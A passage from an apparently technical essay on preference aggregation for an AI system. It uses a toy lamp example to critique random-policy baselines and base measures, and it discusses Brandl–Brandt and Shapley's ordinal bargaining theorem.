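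The premise about random policies also has unattractive consequences, because the number of ways to meet a wish has no reliable connection with how good a claim it is. Suppose "on" means insulting a minority in one of ten ways, and "off" means saying nothing. The argument then gives the higher baseline to the person who wants the insult, because that wish can be met in more ways. If there were ten polite remarks and one insult, the person who wants a polite remark would get the higher baseline.

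The argument is also circular unless something other than the base measure defines a random policy. The 91% baseline comes from giving the eleven settings equal weight. If the system first decides whether to turn the lamp on, the per-state uniform measure gives each person a baseline of 50%. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes drawing the preferred policy of a random theory instead of a random policy, which also gives 50% for the lamp. How easily a wish can be met therefore depends on how the random policy is chosen, so it can't settle which measure is fair.

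In special cases, the 91% describes what would happen without an agreement. If a lottery really will set the lamp unless the two people agree, the person who wants it on gives up something by accepting an even split, and Nash bargaining can use the 91% directly as the fallback. Without such a lottery, the case for a higher baseline is weak.

### Which tests conflict

The designer cannot avoid all of these problems by finding a better fixed measure. By the earlier relabelling argument, no fixed measure can both treat all listed actions alike and ignore duplicates. If duplicates share a weight, somebody has to decide which actions are duplicates. Under return-space volume, the preferences determine this, but in the examples above that measure fails the tests about newcomers and merging groups.

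This does not prove in general that the tests are incompatible. The closest result is Brandl and Brandt's, for finite lists of options. It rules out combining population-consistency with independence of clones, but only for rules that do not assign probabilities. Maximal lotteries and random dictatorship, which do assign probabilities, have both properties. Neither uses ranks, so they avoid the conflict by giving up the base measure.

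Another theorem shows why a rule based only on returns has to use more than the order of people's preferences. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley for two people bargaining over infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a rule depends only on the achievable utilities, and its choice stays the same under any change to the utility numbers that preserves each person's ordering. Shapley proved that such a rule must always favour the same person completely or always choose the fallback.

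The lamp example shows why. Suppose we replace the utility r of the person who wants the lamp on with √r, and the other person's utility 1 − r with 1 − √r. Both people still order the policies as before, and the achievable pairs still form the same segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A rule that depends only on the achievable pairs must therefore choose the same pair as before, and a rule that depends only on the orderings must choose the same policy. A rule can do both only if the r it chooses satisfies r = √r, which means the lamp is always off or always on.

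This result does not apply to return-space volume, which uses how people value lotteries between policies and so rules out replacing r with √r. It also does not apply to ordinary volume and the other fixed measures, because they depend on the policies themselves and not just on the returns, so they need only each person's ordering. For three people, Kıbrıs describes a rule, known as the Shapley–Shubik rule, that uses neither lottery preferences nor facts about the policies themselves, and later work extends it to larger groups. But when two people disagree, a designer who knows only how each of them orders the policies needs some further fact about the policies to find a compromise, and a base measure is one way to supply it.
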